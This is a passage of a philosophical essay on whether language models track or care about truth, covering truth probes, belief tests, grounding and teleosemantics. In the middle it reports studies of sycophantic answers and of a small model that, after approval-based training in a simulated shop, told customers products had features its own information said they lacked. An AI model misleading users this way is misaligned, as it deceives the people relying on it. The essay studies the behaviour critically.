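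The makers' attitudes don't settle the matter either, because premise 3 is about the system. In its published guidance for its models, OpenAI ranks admitting uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong, though the company also has commercial reasons to do well on tests that reward guessing. In the *Language Log* post, the linguist Mark Liberman calls the output of chatbots "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which suggests that the indifference belongs to the people behind them. It could also belong to a user, such as a student who hands in a generated essay without checking it. Engineers may care very much about the accuracy of a fuel gauge, but their concern doesn't make anything matter to the gauge. And if the engineers of a more complex device were careless, that wouldn't show that the device had no states of its own that could be right or wrong.

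If premise 3 is about caring, the facts about training don't settle whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues write in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT and similar programs "cannot care". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from pre-training rewarding only prediction. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, yet it produced some animals that care about the truth for its own sake.

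## What experiments show about language models and truth

Researchers can also test premise 3 on trained models, regardless of what their training rewarded. Some compare a model's claims with the information it has. Others look inside a model for a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. If the model's answers depend on such a state, truth affects its output, though truth may still not matter to the model in the way premise 2 requires.

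### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model processes text in steps called layers. At each layer, it updates a list of numbers for every token, called activations, using information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A probe is a separate, much simpler program that predicts something about the text from some of these numbers, without receiving the text itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

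Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence, and subtracted the average for all the training statements. If *h* is the resulting list of numbers and *w* is a list of weights of the same length, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

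*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)),

where *w*·*h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the correct labels, and the researchers then try the probe on new statements. We can picture each statement as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the weights as a direction in that space. The further a point lies along this direction, the higher the probe's estimate, so researchers call it a truth direction.

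Such probes are often very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that classified statements with 94 per cent accuracy from the activations of a small Llama model. The paper infers that a model sometimes registers the right answer even when it gives a wrong one.

A probe can succeed without detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on statements that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

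Poulis and colleagues' results help explain the failure. Their score for a probe is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities scored almost 1 on other simple statements and almost 0 on negated ones, as we would expect if the probe detected only whether the city and the country belonged together. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same simple statements also did well on negated ones.

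A truth probe can also succeed because the wording of the statements gives the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, measuring how accurately a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using only short sequences of letters and words. On statements comparing two numbers, the classifier was right at least 97 per cent of the time, so a probe's success on those statements is little evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained the classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right only 49 per cent of the time. Probes trained and tested in the same way were right 97 per cent of the time. They therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the possible improvement over wording alone.

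If a probe trained on statements about numbers also works on Spanish vocabulary, the model probably represents something that true statements on both subjects share. That shared feature may not be truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities, but the model would also assign a high probability to a correct sum.

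This is a good reason to hesitate before calling the state a belief, but it is a weaker defense of premise 3, because a model needs something that depends on the right answer to predict 52 rather than 53 after "37 + 15 =". The likelihood explanation would help the premise more if the probes followed popular falsehoods as readily as truths. Tests on sums and city locations can't show whether they do.

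The probes work less well when a statement takes several steps to check. In one of their harder tasks, Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57. The probes had similar difficulty with sums involving two or three operations. The largest model tested had about 9 billion weights, and the problem may lie partly in the probes, which can detect only information found along a single direction.

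*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict how DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning, would answer multiple-choice questions. A linear probe, which uses a single direction for each answer, was right 32 per cent of the time, while a more flexible probe was right 88 per cent. The difference shows that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. It doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 represents truth, because the probes predicted what the model would answer, not whether the answer was true.

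### Four tests for a belief-like state

Researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, on such statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and accepted by most Westerners. They propose four tests for whether a state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree.

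In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the tests to the type of model behind most chatbots. They probed both the main activations and individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

| Test | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to be right | Strong in large models |
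| Coherence | The state is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences | Moderate |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | Achieved when the probe's training data are diverse |
| Use | The state affects what the model outputs | Altering activations along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

The results were most encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard accounts. One of these is a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief if it plays the right role.

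Accuracy is required because a model's true beliefs, if it has any, should help explain its success. This is close to the idea behind success semantics and has a similar limit, in that a model need not be right about everything. If we were learning someone's language, we would start by asking them whether it was raining, and we wouldn't expect them to be right about monetary policy.

We can test whether a model is coherent without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gave a probability of 0.8 to its being even and 0.7 to its being odd would be incoherent. Coherence isn't enough to identify beliefs, though, because other sets of statements are coherent too, such as those that are true in a well-constructed novel or those that most Westerners accept.

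Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) test uniformity in more detail in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind of statement generally worked on the others. A single direction covers statements about both boiling water and Frodo's journey to Mordor, which suggests that it represents something broader than truth about the actual world, perhaps correctness in a given context.

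The same probes scored only about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked a model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. But a student may sincerely change her mind when she hears that someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with her. Similarly, the model's internal state may have changed along with its answer in some cases, and a good probe should not detect a lie in those cases.

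A probe trained on all kinds of statements together, including sycophantic ones, did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues infer that models have both general and specialised truth directions. This fits Mendozza and Søgaard's finding about diverse training data but creates a problem for the test of use.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding some multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it works on an answer. Ying and colleagues steered a small Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along the specialised directions increased this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by about 7 per cent. The model may therefore not use the general direction to answer questions,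 even though that direction best passes the test of uniformity.

Mendozza and Søgaard's result for use is more positive, but it shows a change in behaviour, which is weaker than an improvement in truthfulness. Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output, so a change doesn't by itself show that the model's own variation along the direction being tested normally helps determine its answers. The small effects in Ying and colleagues' experiment leave that in some doubt.

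None of the four tests measures whether the model has anything at stake. Someone who accepts premise 2 can therefore grant that a state passes all four and still deny that it has content. But they would have more difficulty relying on premise 3, because an accurate state that the model uses would make the model's output depend on the truth.

### Knowing one thing and claiming another

A model could represent the truth even if what it tells people depends little on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference to truth in *Machine Bullshit*. They estimate a model's belief in a statement by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigns to the answer "true". They then compare these probabilities with what the model claims when talking to a user.

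Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim:

*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *m*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, *m*₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, *s* is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a model gives four mushrooms probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being safe to eat. The table shows the index for four ways it might describe them to a user.

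| Claims about the four mushrooms | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe | 1 | 0 |
| Safe, safe, safe, unsafe | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe, unsafe, safe, safe | −1 | 0 |

The last model lies every time, and its index is 0 because a liar's claims depend on what the liar believes. This agrees with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A model that is honestly mistaken also has a low index. But the formula would give no score to a model that called every mushroom safe, a clear case of indifference, because there would be no "unsafe" claims to compare with the "safe" ones.

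Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to study how training on human preferences affects language models. In the shop, a model advised customers who could see only the price of each product. The model sometimes had further information, such as whether a phone supported 5G. The researchers varied the information it had about the feature the customer wanted, and compared a small Llama model before and after training that rewarded it for customers' immediate satisfaction.

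| What the model's information said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285. Customers were happier, with more than 80 per cent of replies receiving the top rating. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions, which measured its beliefs, changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

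Ying and colleagues found a possibly related change inside two Llama models. Before fine-tuning, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic answers in both models. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. Fine-tuning seems to have made the models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods.

The shop experiment is an extreme case because its customers couldn't check the claims that pleased them, whereas human raters sometimes can. The models were also small and are now old. The experiment therefore shows what rewarding approval can do, but it doesn't measure how far current chatbots disregard the truth.

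The experiment also gives some support to premise 3 of the stakes argument, since the trained model often recommended a phone for a feature that the phone lacked, according to the model's own information. But the index measures a gap between claims and beliefs, so it can reveal indifference to truth only in a model that has something like beliefs. A defender of step 4, which says that a model's states have no content, can't accept that description, but could say instead that the index compares a model's answers in one format with its answers in another. The experiment would then show that the model is inconsistent, but not that it disregarded something it believed.

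More recent models partly adjust for the risk of being wrong. The four in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment answered less often as the stated penalty for an error rose, which wouldn't be expected of a system wholly indifferent to error. But their scores were negative, so fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right when the penalty was 3 points, and fewer than nine-tenths when it was 9.

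### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that models make errors because the relevant facts often have no way of affecting the output. This differs from Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care about the facts. On Reynolds's account, the remedy is to give the facts a way to affect the output, whatever the model's attitude toward them.

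Reynolds distinguishes two ways in which facts can correct a model's outputs. The first, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability, depends on past human checking. If people fell ill after following an old field guide, and later authors corrected it, a model trained on the later guides benefits from the correction. Training on human writing is not enough for derivative answerability, because some of that writing is propaganda, which its writers adjusted to please an audience or a party rather than to fit the facts.

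Live correction, by contrast, requires a way for new facts to affect the current answer. Suppose mycologists discover next month that a supposedly edible mushroom damages the kidneys. A model whose training has finished can't take account of this unless it can search for the news or someone tells it. Even then, the system must be able to detect a mismatch between the evidence and its answer, using a check that doesn't simply repeat the original error. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a change, and the change must come in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly warns when its readings drift, but nothing gets corrected if everyone ignores the warnings.

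When a language model is trained on problems with checkable answers, such as sums, a program marks its answers and its errors lead to changes in the model. After training, the model keeps the improvement, but the program no longer checks its answers. The model may be very good at arithmetic and still be unable to tell whether a figure in today's news is right.

Reynolds predicts which additions should help with which tasks. A search tool should help a medical chatbot with questions that published guidelines answer, but not with questions that need a fresh measurement from the patient. Giving a model images should help it recognise objects more than measure them. Training on human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. A checker should be more useful if it rarely makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, even if it is no more accurate overall.

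Reynolds has not yet tested these predictions on real models. In the paper's supplement, Reynolds tests the proposed analysis on four simulated worlds, one of which was designed so that the paper's distinctions would be useful. In the others, the distinctions add nothing to a simpler account, are impractical because measurements are noisy, or improve prediction without helping anyone choose a remedy. Reynolds accepts that simulations can't show which of these worlds is most like reality.

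Some earlier results fit the predictions. Reynolds cites a 2021 finding that retrieval reduces invented facts in conversation, and in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, training on approval raised satisfaction while accuracy fell. But these results came before the predictions, and simpler explanations also account for them. Anyone would expect a model to answer a question better when it has the necessary information. Reynolds concedes that this explanation also predicts the contrast between guidelines and measurements. The distinctions will be worth keeping only if they predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than a simple account of what information the system had.

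Even without those tests, the distinction between inherited and live correction helps in assessing premise 3, because it suggests that a model's sensitivity to truth depends on the situation. The same chatbot may be unable to detect its mistake about a user's mushroom, but able to run a program, detect that it fails and fix the error. A defender of the stakes argument can reply that the correction in the second case belongs to the model and its tools together, which is how Reynolds describes it. The defender would then need a principled way to draw the boundary between the model and its tools, since people also rely on instruments and on one another to find their mistakes.

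### Finding a proof that nobody knew

Unproved mathematical conjectures are a demanding test for language models, because the training text contains no proof to copy. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI released another later the same day.

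Valiant's conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row of a two-by-two grid is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The proofs show that this is not true of the permanent.

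Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports Anthropic's proof that computing the permanent takes at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows any multiple of log *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker result. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations, so the true number could be far higher than either bound.

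According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

These proofs are strong evidence against one version of premise 3. A bullshitter succeeds by convincing an audience, but Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows. Neither system could have succeeded by repeating what people commonly say, because nobody had said how to prove the conjecture. The process that produced the proofs must have been sensitive, at many points, to whether one mathematical claim follows from another. So a system can discover difficult truths even if it cannot die and loses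 nothing by failing.

This doesn't contradict premise 1, which is only that truth aids the survival of living things. It also doesn't refute premise 2. Lean distinguishes valid steps from invalid ones very reliably, yet hardly anyone would say that validity matters to Lean. A defender of the stakes argument can say the same of the system that found the proof. People wanted to know whether VP equals VNP, built the checker, and decided that passing it would count as success.

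The system is only partly like the vending machine. The machine's owners could change which coin was right, but nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI could make an invalid proof valid. The system's goal did depend on them, since they could have set it a different task, perhaps even writing invalid proofs that look convincing. But once they had asked for a proof, what counted as a correct one no longer depended on anyone's wishes.

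Mathematics is also a special case. Reynolds notes that a proof checker can correct errors without perceiving anything, but checking inferences can't reveal whether the mushroom in a user's photograph is a death cap. Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from given definitions and axioms, not whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture Valiant had in mind, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

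## Whether a model's internal states are about the world

Step 4 of the stakes argument is that a language model's states have no content of their own. Truth probes show that some of these states vary with whether a sentence is true, but this doesn't establish that they represent anything, since smoke varies with fire without representing anything. Philosophers developed theories of content for people and other animals, and have tried to settle the question by applying those theories to language models.

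### From symbols to vectors

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads her only to more Chinese characters, so she never learns what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that AI programs that manipulate symbols by rules had the same problem. A program might link the symbol "horse" to "animal" and "hooves", but only its users connected any of these symbols with horses.

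*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vector for "Paris" is closer to the one for "Lyon" than to the one for "teaspoon". This makes vectors less arbitrary than symbols, but training still seems to connect words only with other words.

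In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a story that Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and seems to have no way to connect the signal for a coconut with a real one.

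Harnad's remedy was to link symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this leaves the problem unsolved, because if we link the word "dog" to an image of a dog inside the system, we still have to explain what makes the image about dogs. The same question arises if we link the word to other words, to a database or to what another speaker has in mind. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. Other words need a connection to the things they refer to, which they call referential grounding. On this view, giving a system a camera isn't enough to provide that connection, and may not be necessary.

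They don't claim that a model with this connection would understand anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is, and states in a language model could likewise represent things in the world without any understanding of them.

### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière take from teleosemantics the idea that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of doing so.

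We can apply these conditions to a state that concerns Paris. Researchers look for "features" in models, which are patterns of activation that appear when the text concerns a particular subject. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that Claude 3 Sonnet had features for specific entities, and that its features responded to several languages and to images. Suppose a model has a feature for Paris that appears for both "Paris" and "the French capital".

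The feature plausibly carries information about Paris, because what people write about the city depends partly on what it is like. The route is indirect, but most people who have never been near enriched uranium can still think about it because others have told them about it. Williams points out that people often mention absent, past or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. It is a better guide to what coconuts are generally like, which is what most questions about coconuts are about.

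The condition about function is harder to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so smoke from a stage machine isn't a mistake. Pre-training favours states that help a model predict the next token, so their function seems to be tracking text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning. In their simplest case, the judges who compare replies consider only accuracy. If one reply puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other puts it in Lyon, the judges choose the first. Over many such comparisons, training keeps the Paris feature because it helps the model get facts about Paris right. The feature then has the function of carrying information about Paris, and it misrepresents if a description of Lyon sets it off. As with Dretske's stuck fuel gauge, frequent mistakes don't remove the function. But states acquire such functions only in areas where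 the judges emphasised accuracy, so comparisons about geography wouldn't give a model states about mushrooms.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't why models are so impressive, and that it would be odd if it determined whether their internal states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with being impressive, since some very simple animals have states with content.

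This reply is fair, but pre-training may well have produced the Paris feature before fine-tuning began. If so, fine-tuning gave the feature a function only if it strengthened the feature, or kept it from fading, because the feature led to accurate answers. Researchers would have to track the feature through training to find out whether this happened.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines a model that already works so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. On the view that only fine-tuned models refer to things, this model refers to nothing before fine-tuning and to Paris afterwards, even though it has not changed. Since people constantly copy models, there could soon be many identical files of which only some refer to anything, a result Søgaard finds absurd.

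Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result for an imagined untrained network whose numbers match a trained model's by chance. They say that its states represent nothing, as most teleosemanticists say of Swampman. Anyone who accepts that verdict can also accept that only one of Søgaard's files represents Paris. But if researchers lost the records of which file was which, they could not tell from the files which one represented Paris, and both would give the same answer to every question about Paris. This strengthens Richmond's argument about Swampman that the kind of content we use to explain what a system does may not depend on its history.

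### Paris or the word "Paris"

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in some domains. There are many more ways to describe the world than states of the world, so a model can often predict text while storing less information if it tracks what the text is about instead of memorising sentences. For example, there are 499,500 distances between pairs of cities in a list of 1,000, but a model could calculate them all from the cities' latitudes and longitudes, which are only 2,000 numbers.

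Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They report that researchers used probes to identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the activations as if a piece had changed sides, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. So the model was using these states, and training seems to have favoured them because they matched the board.

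Othello is an unusually easy case, however, because a list of moves determines the position on the board. A state that keeps track of everything the moves imply can't be wrong about the board. But people can write falsehoods about Paris, and a model that predicts their writing well will sometimes have to repeat them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a more sceptical conclusion. According to the paper, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words appear together, and fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of a model's output.

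The first part of this is most convincing for simple systems such as Word2Vec, from 2013, which gives each word a single vector and adjusts the vectors to predict which words appear near one another. The abstract of a talk at Umeå University proposes starting with Word2Vec when applying teleosemantics to language models, because it has no attention heads or fine-tuning. Its vectors seem to track aspects of meaning, but training rewarded only predictions about words. Teleosemantics also has to identify what has content, which philosophers call the vehicle of representation. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory asks what the vehicles are in a neural network. Even in Word2Vec, the vehicle could be a word's whole vector, one direction among the vectors, or the distance between two of them, and these might have different functions.

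To see how the possible contents of the Paris feature differ, suppose France moves its capital to Lyon. The news hasn't spread, so most people still write that the capital is Paris, and so does a model whose training ended before the move. (Williams has a similar case in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków.) Whether the model's state is now wrong depends on what training gave that state the function of matching.

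| What the state has the function of matching | Its content | Whether it is accurate after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is" | Yes |
| People's beliefs | People believe that Paris is the capital of France | Yes |
| The facts | Paris is the capital of France | No |

Before the move, all three contents were accurate, so the training history fits each of them. The frog raises the same difficulty, because its ancestors caught things that were both food and small, dark and moving.

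The best reason to think the model's state is about the judges' beliefs is that judges reward answers they believe. If they had all thought that Lyon was the capital of France, fine-tuning would have favoured "Lyon". But a child whose parents praise her for answering "Paris" has a belief about Paris, not about her parents' beliefs, even though they would have taught her a falsehood if they had been wrong. One difference is that the child can act on her belief, for example by taking a train to Paris, and may discover that she was wrong. A text-only model can't do that, though a model with a search tool comes closer.

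The proposal about beliefs is also hard to extend to training on answers that a program can check. When the program runs a model's code and rewards the model only if the code works, people's beliefs about the code don't affect the reward. So the same model might have some states about what code does and others about what people believe about France.

Even if *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, step 4 is false as stated, because a state that represents word statistics or people's beliefs has content and can misrepresent them. A defender of the stakes argument would have to make the narrower claim that a model's states are never about things like mushrooms and cities. That claim may matter less than it seems, since the paper also argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, without representing it.

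Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that language models represent the world directly, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that the models' makers construct. But Ruyant is asking what a language model represents in the way that a scientist's model represents a planet or an economy. That question is about what people can use the whole system to represent, so answering it leaves open whether a state inside the system is about Paris.

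### Selection by people

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals that lack language, which evolution selected for how well they found food and escaped danger. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that this process depends on human raters for its connection with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that a text-only model can access truths about the world only through the people who supply its data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

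Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection depends on people, but they distinguish how a state gets its content from whether it has any. A person's thoughts about uranium also depend on what others have said, yet they are about uranium however anyone interprets them. This answers part of the objection. But someone who reads about uranium has already seen metal and felt heat, so she has other thoughts that don't depend on testimony, whereas a text-only model depends on testimony for everything. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference from living things. Their two conditions don't take it into account, so Cojocariu needs a further condition, such as direct contact with at least some of the things a system represents.

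Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objects that engineers also adjust the controller that holds an oven at a steady temperature, and they keep the settings that work. If this sort of process gives content to a language model's states, it is unclear why it wouldn't give content to the controller's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that it does, in the modest sense in which a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge. But then the coin detector in the vending machine may also have content of its own, because its makers chose it to detect quarters.

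Papineau calls the meaning of codes derived because someone chose it, and this may distinguish the coin detector from a language model. The makers of the coin detector decided what its state would stand for, but nobody decided that a particular pattern in a language model would stand for Paris. Developers chose the goal of training, and the pattern arose because it helped to achieve that goal. In this respect, training is more like breeding dogs for their sense of smell than like inventing a code. The breeder decides which dogs have puppies, but when a dog smells a rabbit, its perception is about the rabbit however the breeder interprets it.

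Survival has only a small part in this theory. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that selection favours a state because the information it carries helped "the system's persistence and/or reproduction". In their account of fine-tuning, an internal state that helps to produce true answers persists, but the model doesn't cease to exist when it gives a false one. Williams follows Shea in treating learning from feedback as enough to determine what counts as success for a system, so a system can have states with content even if its errors never put it at risk.

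A body isn't enough either, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. In a system called SayCan, a language model divided requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into steps for a robot, like finding a sponge. The developers didn't retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the body added nothing to what the model's states represented. In later systems, such as RT-2, developers did train the model to choose actions that achieve a goal. This training could give the model's states new functions by keeping those that helped the robot pick up the sponge, even if the robot had nothing to lose.

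### Maps inside a model

Other theories explain content by structure. A map represents a country partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between towns. Some neuroscientists think rats have a similar map in their brains. Each of a rat's "place cells" is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so the rat may use these connections to plan a route.

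Language models contain similar correspondences. Researchers who probed Llama-2 models could work out from the activations where places are and when events happened. In other text-only models, the vectors for colour words had some of the same relations as the colours themselves, so words for similar colours had similar vectors.

Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation, because matches are very common. The distances between some states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can also be a side effect. If people's writing about places reflects geography, a model that captures patterns in their writing will reflect geography too, even if it uses only those patterns. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and that the system's success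 depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

There is some evidence of this sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues gave models a question about the capital of France with its answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector to their activations that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", it could make the model answer "Beijing". But often the vector only raised the right city in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

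It is harder to show that a model's success depends on its internal states matching the world. Williams thinks that a model with only pre-training succeeds when it predicts a probable word, whereas fine-tuning can make giving true answers part of a model's task. But we can't tell from a model's task how it does the task. A model that only predicts text might still use an accurate internal map. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the right answer and change it.

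Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's internal states are about the world. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry to match either the actual capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

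In the closest experiment so far, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed models' activations for a city's name so that they fitted its true latitude and longitude less well. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Making the activations fit the true location better helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could. These results suggest that the models used something like a map. But Chen and colleagues didn't try changing how well the activations fitted the word statistics, so we can't tell whether it was a map of places or of how people write about places.

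The structural theory, at least in Williams's version, doesn't require a system to be alive. A rat's place cells represent locations because the rat uses the relations between those cells to find its way, not because it may starve if it plans its route badly. Survival is relevant only as one possible reason that reaching a place counts as success.

### Relations among words

A state's meaning may also consist in its relations to other states, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Someone who has the concept of a capital, for example, will infer from "Paris is the capital of France" that the French government is probably in Paris. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models have meaning of this kind. As Søgaard describes their position, models grasp how words relate to one another but not what the words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill think this gap is smaller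 than it seems, because many meaningful terms have "no discernible referent at all".

If conceptual role is enough for content, step 4 is false, and a model needs neither a body nor anything at stake. The main objection is that many different worlds could fit the same relations. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Suppose that a model has *n* states and that a relation *R* holds between some pairs of them. Any *n* objects can be matched one-to-one with these states. We can then define a relation *S* that holds between two objects exactly when *R* holds between the matching states. *S* has the same structure as *R*, whatever the objects are. If we match "Paris" with a spoon and "France" with a cup, the spoon bears *S* to the cup just as "Paris" bears *R* to "France". So if we say only that some relation in the world has the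 same structure as a relation in the model, we say little more than that the world contains enough objects.

Søgaard has two replies. The first is that language models use a fixed measure of how close two vectors are, so we can't choose any relation we like inside the model. The second is that the relations in the world must be recognisable ones, such as distance in space or being a kind of something. The fixed measure doesn't help much by itself, because the relation in Newman's argument is invented among the spoons and cups, not inside the model. Restricting the relations to recognisable ones does help, but it leaves open who has to recognise them. If people do, content depends on interpreters again, which a solution to the grounding problem was supposed to avoid. Williams's requirement is a better answer to Newman's argument, since the relation between the spoon and the cup does nothing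 to explain why a model answers questions about France correctly.

Søgaard also argues from the fact that researchers can translate between languages without a dictionary. Suppose that one program learns vectors from English text and another learns them from German text, with these distances between words:

| English words | German words | Distance in each language |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | Hund, Katze | 2 |
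| cat, car | Katze, Auto | 4 |
| dog, car | Hund, Auto | 5 |

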